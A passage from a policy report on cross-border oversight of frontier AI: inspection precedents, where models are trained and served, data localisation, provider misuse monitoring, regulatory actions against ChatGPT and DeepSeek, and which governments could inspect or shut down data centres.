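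The inspectors' right to choose the records would suit an AI inspection well, because a developer that selects its own evidence can leave out the tests that went badly. The PCAOB had the advantage that listed companies and their auditors are public knowledge, whereas outsiders may not know which models a developer has trained but not released. An AI inspector would first need a complete list of models, training runs and serious incidents, with a penalty for leaving anything out. American rules also require auditors to keep their working papers for seven years. Without a similar duty, a developer might have no record of a test it ran a few months earlier.

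Inspectors could read test reports, security logs and incident records in a supervised room in the developer's country, so the most sensitive pages would not have to leave the building. This arrangement would not work for model weights, because inspectors have to run a model to learn what it can do.

For that, the SWIFT arrangement is the closer precedent, since analysts queried a large collection of data while overseers checked the queries. But SWIFT sent its data to the government that wanted it, and a developer would strongly resist doing the same with its weights. The developer could instead keep the weights and let inspectors send queries to them, with technical controls to protect both sides.

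The overseers' power to block a search is more troublesome. Overseers in Washington checked whether the Treasury had evidence of a link to terrorism, which is a fairly clear test, and they protected people outside the programme. Overseers at an AI inspection would more likely protect the developer or its government, and they could block a query that would expose a dangerous ability. A safer rule might let them delay a query but require a record, which both governments could read, of every query they stopped. Interviews raise a similar problem, because an engineer may not speak freely about a company's failures with an official from home in the room, as Chinese officials were during the PCAOB's interviews.

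A trading ban is harder to copy. It worked on China because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and because Congress had tied the ban to the PCAOB's findings and a fixed deadline. After almost two decades of failed talks, the two sides signed an agreement 20 months after the law passed. The EU could make access to its market depend on inspections in the same way, and a US developer with many European customers would have good reason to accept. A small country would have much less influence. The United States would also have little influence over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, since Americans can download the model even if the company does no business in the US.

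The Chinese case also shows how companies can escape inspection by leaving a market. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB then gradually lost its authority to inspect their audit papers, and American investors could no longer buy their shares there. A stock market regulator can tolerate that outcome because its job is to protect people who invest in its market. But an AI developer that left a market to avoid inspection could still be building a model that endangers the people who live there.

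## How far data rules decide where frontier models are trained and run

A developer that can leave a market to avoid inspection can also choose where to train and run its models. It makes these two choices separately, and data rules may influence each. The rules have had little visible effect on where companies train frontier models, but they matter more for where companies run them, especially when the customers are hospitals, banks or public bodies.

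### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch relied on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

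Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of known chip clusters, and China had 15%. China's lower figure in 2026 doesn't prove a decline, because it measures something different. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, since outsiders know so little about China's computing infrastructure. Counting by owner instead, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

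The largest sites are even more concentrated. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), companies were running or building about 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, three of them in China.

These shares are only a rough guide to where companies train frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. A chart by Poleg, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all frontier training to the United States and China. But it assigns training by the country associated with each model, so a model that an American developer trained in Norway would still add to the American total.

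### Why developers train where they do

A frontier AI developer needs a very large number of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI (2026). US export controls limit which of them Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chips do not make up for this shortfall. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, though the number of smuggled chips could be less than half or more than twice its central figure.

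The chips are also expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, puts the hardware cost of the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion. Colossus needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Frontier developers also attract data centres to the countries where they are based. The think tank interface doubts that Europe's planned public "gigafactories" for AI will find enough users, because Europe has only one leading developer, Mistral.

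Electricity matters mostly because of the time it takes to get a grid connection. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, a US site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, doubling electricity prices by $441 million, and losing state tax incentives by $338 million. An approved project takes about 24 months to start running in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

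The model does not estimate the effect of data rules, but it allows a rough comparison. Finland and Germany both apply the GDPR, yet Finland was one of the most attractive countries in the model and Germany was the least attractive. Countries with the same data protection law can therefore differ widely in attractiveness. The comparison would be more useful if the model covered sites larger than 100 megawatts, which is no longer enough for frontier training.

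Chinese developers are the most likely exception. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers. To do so, they have to take their training data out of China, which may require a security assessment under China's data export rules. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from one Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, to train a model on rented servers there.

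### Why public text escapes most localisation

Developers pre-train models largely on text from the public web. A program called a crawler requests each page, as a browser would, and saves a copy. FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, takes up 44 terabytes and would fit on a few large hard drives. A developer can move such a collection to any data centre for a trivial sum compared with the cost of the chips, and can reuse it for later models.

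Localisation laws rarely prevent foreign crawlers from collecting public web pages. If a law requires a local copy, the website's original satisfies it. Transfer restrictions normally apply to whoever sends data abroad, and it is hard to say who that is when a foreign crawler collects a public page. In a related case, *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish woman who put personal details about her colleagues on a web page had not transferred the data to a country outside the EU, although people there could open the page.

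Other parts of data protection law can still apply to the developer, such as the duty to have a legal basis for using personal data. Localisation rules also still matter for non-public data, such as patient files and bank records, because a developer has to get it from an organisation that must follow those rules.

Data protection law in Europe held up Meta's pre-training on users' posts for almost a year but did not prevent it. In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would restart, with revised notices and an objection form. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May, and Meta began using the posts four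 days later.

The law delayed Meta's use of the posts by about 11 months and led the company to give users more information. It did not require Meta to train the models in Europe. The dispute was about whether Meta could use the posts at all, so training in a European data centre would not have settled it.

### Fine-tuning on local records

Data rules have more influence when an organisation adapts a finished model to its own records. The French hospital may be unable to send its patient files to Texas, but the developer or a cloud company can bring a copy of the weights to Europe. The hospital could then fine-tune the model in a European data centre. It could instead download an open model and fine-tune it on its own computers.

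This only works if suitable chips are available nearby. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of these offer the processors used for AI. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with such processors, and all other countries together had 52. A local-only rule would not move the fine-tuning into a country that has no such region. A hospital there might have to buy its own chips, use a smaller model that runs on ordinary servers, or do without.

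Data rules can clearly decide where an organisation fine-tunes a model, because the records are hard to move and the weights are easy to copy. It is hard to say how often they do, because public figures on where organisations fine-tune models are scarce.

### Storage, computation and staff access

Inference is easier to spread across countries than training, because a provider can put copies of a model in many data centres and each request needs only a small part of one. Local customers also give providers a reason to build locally. The Carnegie Endowment lists data localisation requirements among the factors that affect demand for a data centre. In its model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, while an 18-month delay lowers it by nearly 9%. A localisation law that brought in 5% more revenue could therefore almost offset an 18-month delay in connecting to the grid. The figures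 are illustrative and describe a US site, and the model does not test whether any actual law has this effect.

A customer who buys "European data residency" needs to check where the provider stores prompts, answers and files, where chips process the prompts, and where the staff who can view the data work. A provider may restrict one of these locations without restricting the others.

In late 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation listed storage and computation separately. Customers could choose Europe for both. In several other places, including Japan and India, OpenAI offered regional storage but did not promise regional computation. An Indian company's saved prompts could therefore stay in India even if a computer in another country had processed them.

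Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud with routing options much like those of AWS. With every option, it kept stored data in the geography the customer chose. Google Cloud let customers pick a region for its Gemini models or use a global option, which did not guarantee where the computation took place. In early 2026, Anthropic's own service added a setting that kept inference in the United States at a higher price. Customers who wanted Claude to run only in Europe had to buy it through a cloud company.

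Even then, a data rule may keep a customer from using the newest model. A bank that must keep its computation in Europe could not use Fable 5.1 through AWS in Frankfurt and would have to choose Opus 5.5 or another company's model.

None of these routing choices determines who can see the data, and remote access from abroad can itself be a transfer. A customer therefore needs a separate promise about access by support staff and by the people who review suspected misuse.

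### Whether regional processing turns off misuse monitoring

Providers look for misuse mainly by checking prompts and answers with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. They also keep some conversations for a time so that software or staff can look for patterns. A person planning a cyberattack might divide the work into many requests that look harmless unless a reviewer reads them together.

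Running a model in another region does not have to stop either kind of monitoring. A provider can install the classifiers and keep the logs there. A no-retention option affects log review much more, because it leaves reviewers with little or nothing to read.

The providers handled this differently in their documentation from 2025:

- OpenAI normally kept logs for monitoring abuse for up to 30 days. But customers who wanted their data stored outside the United States had to be eligible for one of two settings that excluded nearly all customer content from those logs.
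- Google could keep prompts that its classifiers had found suspicious for up to 30 days, in the region the customer had chosen. Customers could apply to opt out.
- Microsoft kept the prompts it needed for abuse reviews in the customer's geography, and used reviewers in Europe for European deployments. Approved customers could turn off this storage and the human review.
- Anthropic offered some business customers zero retention of their prompts and answers, but kept the results of its safety classifiers.

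At OpenAI, choosing a region outside the United States meant less monitoring. At Google and Microsoft, it changed where logs were stored, and customers needed a separate exemption to turn logging off. The difference came from the companies' product decisions, since data residency does not itself require a provider to delete prompts.

Retention requirements have since become stricter for at least some of the most capable models. AWS keeps its Fable logs in the region that processed the request, which satisfies a rule about where data is stored and still lets reviewers examine the logs. This would not be enough for a customer whose contract or law forbids the provider from keeping patient data. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

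These documents describe what customers can choose, but not how many choose it or how much misuse goes unnoticed as a result.

### Orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Regulators have also used data protection law to cut services off from their users. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check. It did not have to move the model to Italy. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine.

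The orders against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, were more directly about location. DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data in China, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. When the Garante asked about this, DeepSeek's two companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply completely inadequate.

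The order it issued that day, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), immediately and indefinitely prohibited the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, and left the wider inquiry open. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still use the chatbot through its website.

South Korea achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

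In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps, stop the transfers to China or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June she instead reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which required both companies to review the report.

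By August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should have to judge complicated disputes about data transfers, and warns that an app could count as illegal in one EU country and legal in another. But Kamp had few alternatives, because DeepSeek had ignored her and Apple and Google had European subsidiaries she could write to.

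In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly about false answers, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026). The settlement did not cover the transfers to China, so it did not resolve the Garante's complaint.

The United States acted later, and its order does not affect private use. In late July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and any products other companies had developed using DeepSeek. It published the order on 19 October. One reason was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities might gain access to sensitive American data, according to ChinaTechNews' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Agencies may struggle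 to find every outside product that contains a DeepSeek model, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

### Why DeepSeek's weights stayed available

DeepSeek offers a chatbot and also publishes the weights of its models. When someone in Italy uses the chatbot, their prompts go to DeepSeek's servers in China. If they instead download the weights and run the model on a computer in Milan, their prompts stay in Milan.

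The Garante's order applied to the personal data that DeepSeek processed through its service, so it gave other websites no reason to remove the model's weights. People could still download them from sites including Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The weights might also contain personal data, but that would be a separate complaint, and it would affect many Western models too.

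A regulator that did want to ban the weights would struggle to enforce the ban, because anyone with a copy can put it on another website or pass it on directly. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This could make a dangerous model harder to find, but it would not remove the copies that people already have.

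Strict data rules can make open-weight models more attractive, since an organisation that runs a model itself does not need to send prompts to anyone. But without a provider, monitoring is left to whoever runs the model, and while a hospital might do it, a criminal would not. Gomes describes how free tools now let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, without a cloud company that could notice misuse.

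### Foreign models in China

China controls which models the public can use as well as where the public's data goes. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run from abroad. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. The rules do not cover an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

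A foreign developer could not run its own service in China just by storing prompts in Shanghai. It would also face other obstacles, including limits on foreign companies in the cloud market.

American developers have also chosen not to offer their models in China. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Because both sides restrict access, it is hard to say how much Chinese data rules alone contribute to the absence of American models. Open-weight models are again the main exception, because a Chinese company can download a foreign model and run it in China, though it must follow the same rules if it offers the service to the public.

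### How strong the effect is at each stage

The table shows how strongly data rules influence where each stage takes place. "Strong" means the rules often decide the location, and "weak" means other factors usually do.

| Stage | Influence of data rules | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Weak. Chips, money and fast access to power matter more, and public text is easy to move | Developers rarely disclose where they train each model. China's export rules may matter more for Chinese developers that rent chips abroad |
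| Fine-tuning on local records | Probably strong for health, finance and government records, if the country has suitable chips | There are few figures on where organisations do this work |
| Inference | Moderate overall. Strong for customers who must keep data in a region, weak for public chatbots | Providers publish the regions they offer, but little about how much traffic stays in them |
| Log storage | Strong when providers keep logs, because they can store them by region without moving the model | Documents rarely show which staff open the logs, or how much misuse goes unseen when there are none |

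## Authority over data centres run by foreign companies

A government that wants hospitals and banks to process their AI requests within its borders needs data centres there. But if foreign companies run those data centres, the companies' home governments can also give orders about the computers inside.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

To estimate how often this happens, Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024 with an AI search tool, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They left out the United States. By the end of the third quarter they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, some existing and some planned, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

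A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services. Well-known companies, such as AWS, Huawei and Orange, counted as operators by default, and each case was then reviewed. Companies that supplied only money or hardware did not count.

US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment value because they included many of the most expensive ones. Among projects with reported AI uses, those operated by US companies accounted for 56% of the value.

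| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

In 26 countries, every identified operator of projects with a known value was American. In eight, every one was Chinese.

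The paper then estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The first term, 0.54, is the share of capacity in the United States, where the government has territorial authority. Multiplying the share everywhere else, 0.46, by the American operators' share of investment abroad, 0.48, gives about 0.22, the share of capacity that the United States could claim authority over through the operators' nationality. The total is 76%, or 80% using the figure for AI projects. These are shares of capacity open to a legal claim, which may fail in practice.

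### How reliable the estimate is

The largest gap is the 36% of investment value with no known operator, which the sum counts as entirely non-American. If US companies operated the same share of it as they do of the rest, they would operate 0.48 ÷ 0.64 = 75% of the value abroad, and the total would be 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75, or roughly 0.88. If they operated all of that 36%, the total would be about 0.93.

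The 0.88 may be too high. The researchers' starting list included ten American companies and only four from outside the United States and China, so they were more likely to miss a small local operator than a large American one like Microsoft. On the other hand, some projects have no known operator because they are still being planned, and American companies may win those contracts.

The dataset also misses many Chinese projects, because some governments deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure. Data centres in China are less likely to have American operators, so a full count would reduce the US share. Epoch AI later estimated that 72% of recently added AI computing power was in the United States and 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. If US companies operated all of the computing power in the United States, none in China and 56% of the rest, their share would be 0.72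 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 0.82. This rough calculation mixes two datasets, but it suggests that including the missing Chinese projects would not overturn the result.

Investment is a weak measure of computing capacity. Using it assumes a dollar buys the same capacity everywhere, but labour costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. A hall of ordinary servers may cost as much as a smaller hall of AI chips and be far less useful for running a frontier model. The value of many projects was also unknown. The 0.54 figure comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, and covers only the very large data centres of the biggest cloud and internet companies.

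"Operator" also covers companies with very different powers. Equinix, one of the American companies on the list, mainly rents out space and electricity to customers who bring their own servers. A US order could make Equinix cut off a customer's power, but it could not make Equinix hand over the weights or logs on that customer's machines, whereas AWS could often do both.

A government can avoid foreign operators, but its data centre may be less capable or open later. Projects worth over $10 billion in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Even these may depend on American suppliers, since Richardson and colleagues found chips designed in the United States in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

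### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments could use operators to oversee AI developers, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed. Regulators depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. But developers often rent their chips, so the company that rents them out could provide a second source of evidence. The proposal gives cloud companies four jobs:

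- **Security:** they protect weights and other secrets from theft.
- **Record-keeping:** they record who their large customers are and how much computing power each one uses.
- **Verification:** they check those records against what developers tell the regulator.
- **Enforcement:** they refuse or cut off customers that break the rules.

Much of the record-keeping would need only billing data. A cloud company can estimate the total number of operations a customer runs by multiplying the number of chips rented by their maximum speed, the rental time and the share of that speed a typical job achieves. Heim and colleagues calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations, then the US reporting threshold, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Few customers rent that many, so most businesses would be unaffected.

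A cloud company could not tell from billing data which texts a developer used or whether it ran a safety test. To check, the cloud company would need the customer's code and data, or new technical methods for proving facts about them. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold. Some cloud companies have a financial interest in the developers they would be checking. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted outside scrutiny of the cloud companies too.

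The plan is harder to carry out across borders. If the American operator in Frankfurt reported a European customer's activity to Washington, the operator might break EU privacy law. Foreign customers might also suspect that the US government wanted the reports for spying. The CLOUD Act has already caused disputes over data held abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence work. If only one country imposed such duties, developers could rent chips in another country.

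Heim and colleagues suggested that operators could report to the customer's own government, if it was an ally, and that the two governments could then share some of the information. Countries that refused to join might lose access to advanced chips, though this would work only while the United States and its allies controlled the supply.

The United States began to adopt parts of the plan and then retreated. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's legislature passed a bill imposing similar duties on operators of large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

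Export controls came closer to giving the United States authority over foreign data centres. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme under which approved data centres abroad could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their security and their customers, and accept on-site reviews. The programme was mainly meant to keep chips away from American adversaries, so its inspectors would not have tested whether models were safe.

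### Data embassies

Governments can also agree in advance whose law applies inside a data centre. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, wanted its government to keep working even if an enemy destroyed its servers or occupied its territory. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases, such as the population and land registers, in a data centre that Luxembourg's government runs.

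The two countries needed a separate treaty to protect this "data embassy" because it is not a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg agreed that its officials would not enter or search the premises without Estonia's permission, and so gave up the power to enforce its law in a few rooms on its own territory. If Estonia ran an AI model there, Luxembourg could not inspect the model without Estonia's consent, although Luxembourg would still control the building's electricity supply.

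The Estonian arrangement covers only the Estonian state's own systems. Saudi Arabia proposed something much broader in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of data centre:

- A "private hub" would be for a foreign government's own use, with immunities much like Estonia's.
- An "extended hub" would belong to a company but operate under a foreign country's law, if the two governments agreed.
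- In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would keep its customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce that country's court orders.

Such a law could make oversight easier or harder, depending on the country chosen. If an American developer stored its weights in a hub under US law, Saudi Arabia would have agreed in advance to help with American court orders. Germany has made no such agreement for the copy in Frankfurt. But a developer might prefer a country with weak AI rules. The host could then give up its own authority without any other government gaining a practical way to inspect the model. An agreement between the governments could prevent this by naming a safety inspector with a right of entry.

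### American conditions on Gulf campuses

The United States has used its control over chips to influence who runs data centres in the Gulf. In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against the diversion of American technology.

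In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It made the sales conditional on security and reporting requirements. Washington used the licence to impose these requirements because neither company is American, so it could not rely on the authority it has over American operators.

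The United States then gave up much of this influence. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE government and approved companies. These companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies in the country such as Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, among other reasons. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that the department moved the UAE into a group of trusted export partners that had never included any other Arab state.

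Without individual licences, the Commerce Department loses a regular chance to demand reports or security measures before a shipment. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return. The United States could still restore the licence requirement, but that would affect future chips much more than those already installed.

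The rule also promised favourable treatment for licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. Whatever the reasons for it, the change shows that conditions based on export licences can disappear within months, well within the lifetime of a data centre.

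### European sovereign cloud rules

European governments, by contrast, want to keep the US government from reading their data or interrupting their services. Services that promise this are usually called "sovereign clouds", but the promises vary. In January 2026 AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own German companies and staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so the US government can give orders to the parent company. France's SecNumCloud standard is stricter and limits foreign shareholdings in the provider. S3NS, a company set up to meet that standard and controlled by the French company Thales, runs Google's cloud software. The United States has no direct authority over S3NS, but it could order Google to stop supplying updates.

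The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules on 3 June 2026 in the Cloud and AI Development Act. They would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy, and would sort them into four assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describe the main criteria:

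| Level | Location and staff | Foreign ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | Allowed |
| 2 | Staff must also be in the EU | Allowed, if the provider can prevent foreign governments from reading customer data, disrupting the service or imposing their own sanctions |
| 3 | Staff must also be EU citizens | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country |
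| 4 | At least as strict as level 3 | Forbidden, and no foreign company or state may control the development of the software |

Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an independent audit for the other levels, with a review every year. The text published by the Council of the European Union would require member states to decide which public activities need level 2 or higher. A French public hospital might need at least level 2 if France found that the hospital's work helps to preserve public order, but otherwise level 1 would be enough.

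The Commission could approve a foreign country for level 3 only if the country had an adequacy decision under the GDPR and no measures to force cloud companies to disrupt their services, among other conditions. The United States would probably not qualify. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes the coincidence that the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came only nine days after the Commission published its proposal.

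Even level 4 would leave some dependence on American companies. The criteria don't cover hardware, so a provider could fill its data centre with Nvidia chips. It's less clear whether a provider could offer an American frontier model. The Act uses another EU law's definition of software, which refers to computer code, and lawyers could argue about whether a model's weights count as code. If they do, level 4 might rule out American models. If they don't, a European operator could offer one while its American developer still controlled new versions.

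The criteria could also restrict safety monitoring. From level 2 up, data generated by using the service could not leave the EU. An American developer wanting to review suspicious prompts from a European ministry would therefore need reviewers in the EU. At levels 3 and 4, the provider might also have to employ EU citizens for this work.

Public bodies could buy a service outside the scheme if no recognised service was an adequate alternative or the cost was disproportionate. A ministry that wanted the newest American model might well use this exception. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. Some non-EU companies and groups object that the Act discriminates against them, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews'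 *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The Act was still a proposal later that month, and most of its duties would not apply until at least a year after its adoption.

### Who could order an inspection or a shutdown

The proposed Act would give national authorities powers to inspect premises, copy records and question staff, but only the country where the provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules. If the American operator's European head office were in Dublin, German officials who doubted the Frankfurt site's compliance would have to ask Ireland to investigate, and Ireland would normally have two months to reply. Inspectors could use these powers only to look for breaches of the Act, such as foreign access to customer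 data, and not to find out whether a model helps people attack computer networks.

The table shows who could give a legally binding order under each arrangement. It leaves out other laws that might apply to the model's developer.

| Arrangement | Inspection | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia | Estonia. Luxembourg would have to end or break the treaty |
| Saudi virtual hub, as drafted | The chosen foreign country, with Saudi help | The chosen country's courts, for the customer's data. Saudi Arabia would still control the site's power supply |
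| Abu Dhabi site run by a US company | The UAE. The United States could demand records from the company, and send officials if the UAE agreed | The UAE, or the United States through the company |
| Abu Dhabi site run by G42 | The UAE. US officials would need its consent | The UAE. The United States could stop new chips and American technical support |
| American-owned cloud in the EU | The host country under its general laws. The country of main establishment under the proposed Act | The host country, or the United States through the parent company, unless the European subsidiary could refuse |
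| European-owned cloud at level 4 | The same European authorities | The host country. The United States could put pressure only on suppliers |

Even a European-owned data centre in Frankfurt would have lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic disabled it in June 2026. To keep the model running, the operator would have needed its own copy of the weights and the ability to run the model without the developer's help. American developers have little reason to provide such a copy, since it would be easier to misuse or steal once outside their control, and US export rules might forbid them to share it.

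## What the EU, UK, US and China may demand from frontier developers

A government that controls a data centre can reach the machines inside it, but the developer holds most of the evidence about a model's safety. Governments obtain that evidence in different ways. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can demand documents and access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, have relied on developers' consent. California requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and China requires companies to register AI services before the public can use them.

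The table compares these powers. The entries for the UK, the US and China show the position at the start of 2026.

| Authority | What triggers its authority | What it may demand | Before or after release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Documents, answers and access to the model, including its weights | After release. How far it can act earlier is disputed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |
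| UK's AISI | The developer's agreement | What the developer agrees to | Both | None |
| CAISI | The developer's agreement, except for published weights | What the developer agrees to | Both | None |
| California | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use | Both | Up to $1 million per violation |
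| China's internet regulator | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | A security assessment, and explanations of the training data and algorithms | Both | Fines under other laws, suspension, or blocking of a foreign service |

### How the AI Act applies to a developer in Texas

Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the AI Act applies to the Texas developer once it places its model on the EU market. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission when it knows a model it is developing will meet the threshold, so at least one duty can start before the model is finished. Developers of models on the market before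 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy available to the AI Office for ten years, and answers the office's questions. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the developer. Developers of open-source models are exempt, unless their models pose systemic risk.

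This duty resembles Denmark's rule on company accounts. Article 54 doesn't specify where the representative must store the documents, but somebody in the EU has to be able to produce them. For a model with systemic risk, the documents include a description of the developer's tests and their results, but not the weights or the raw test logs, which can stay in Texas.

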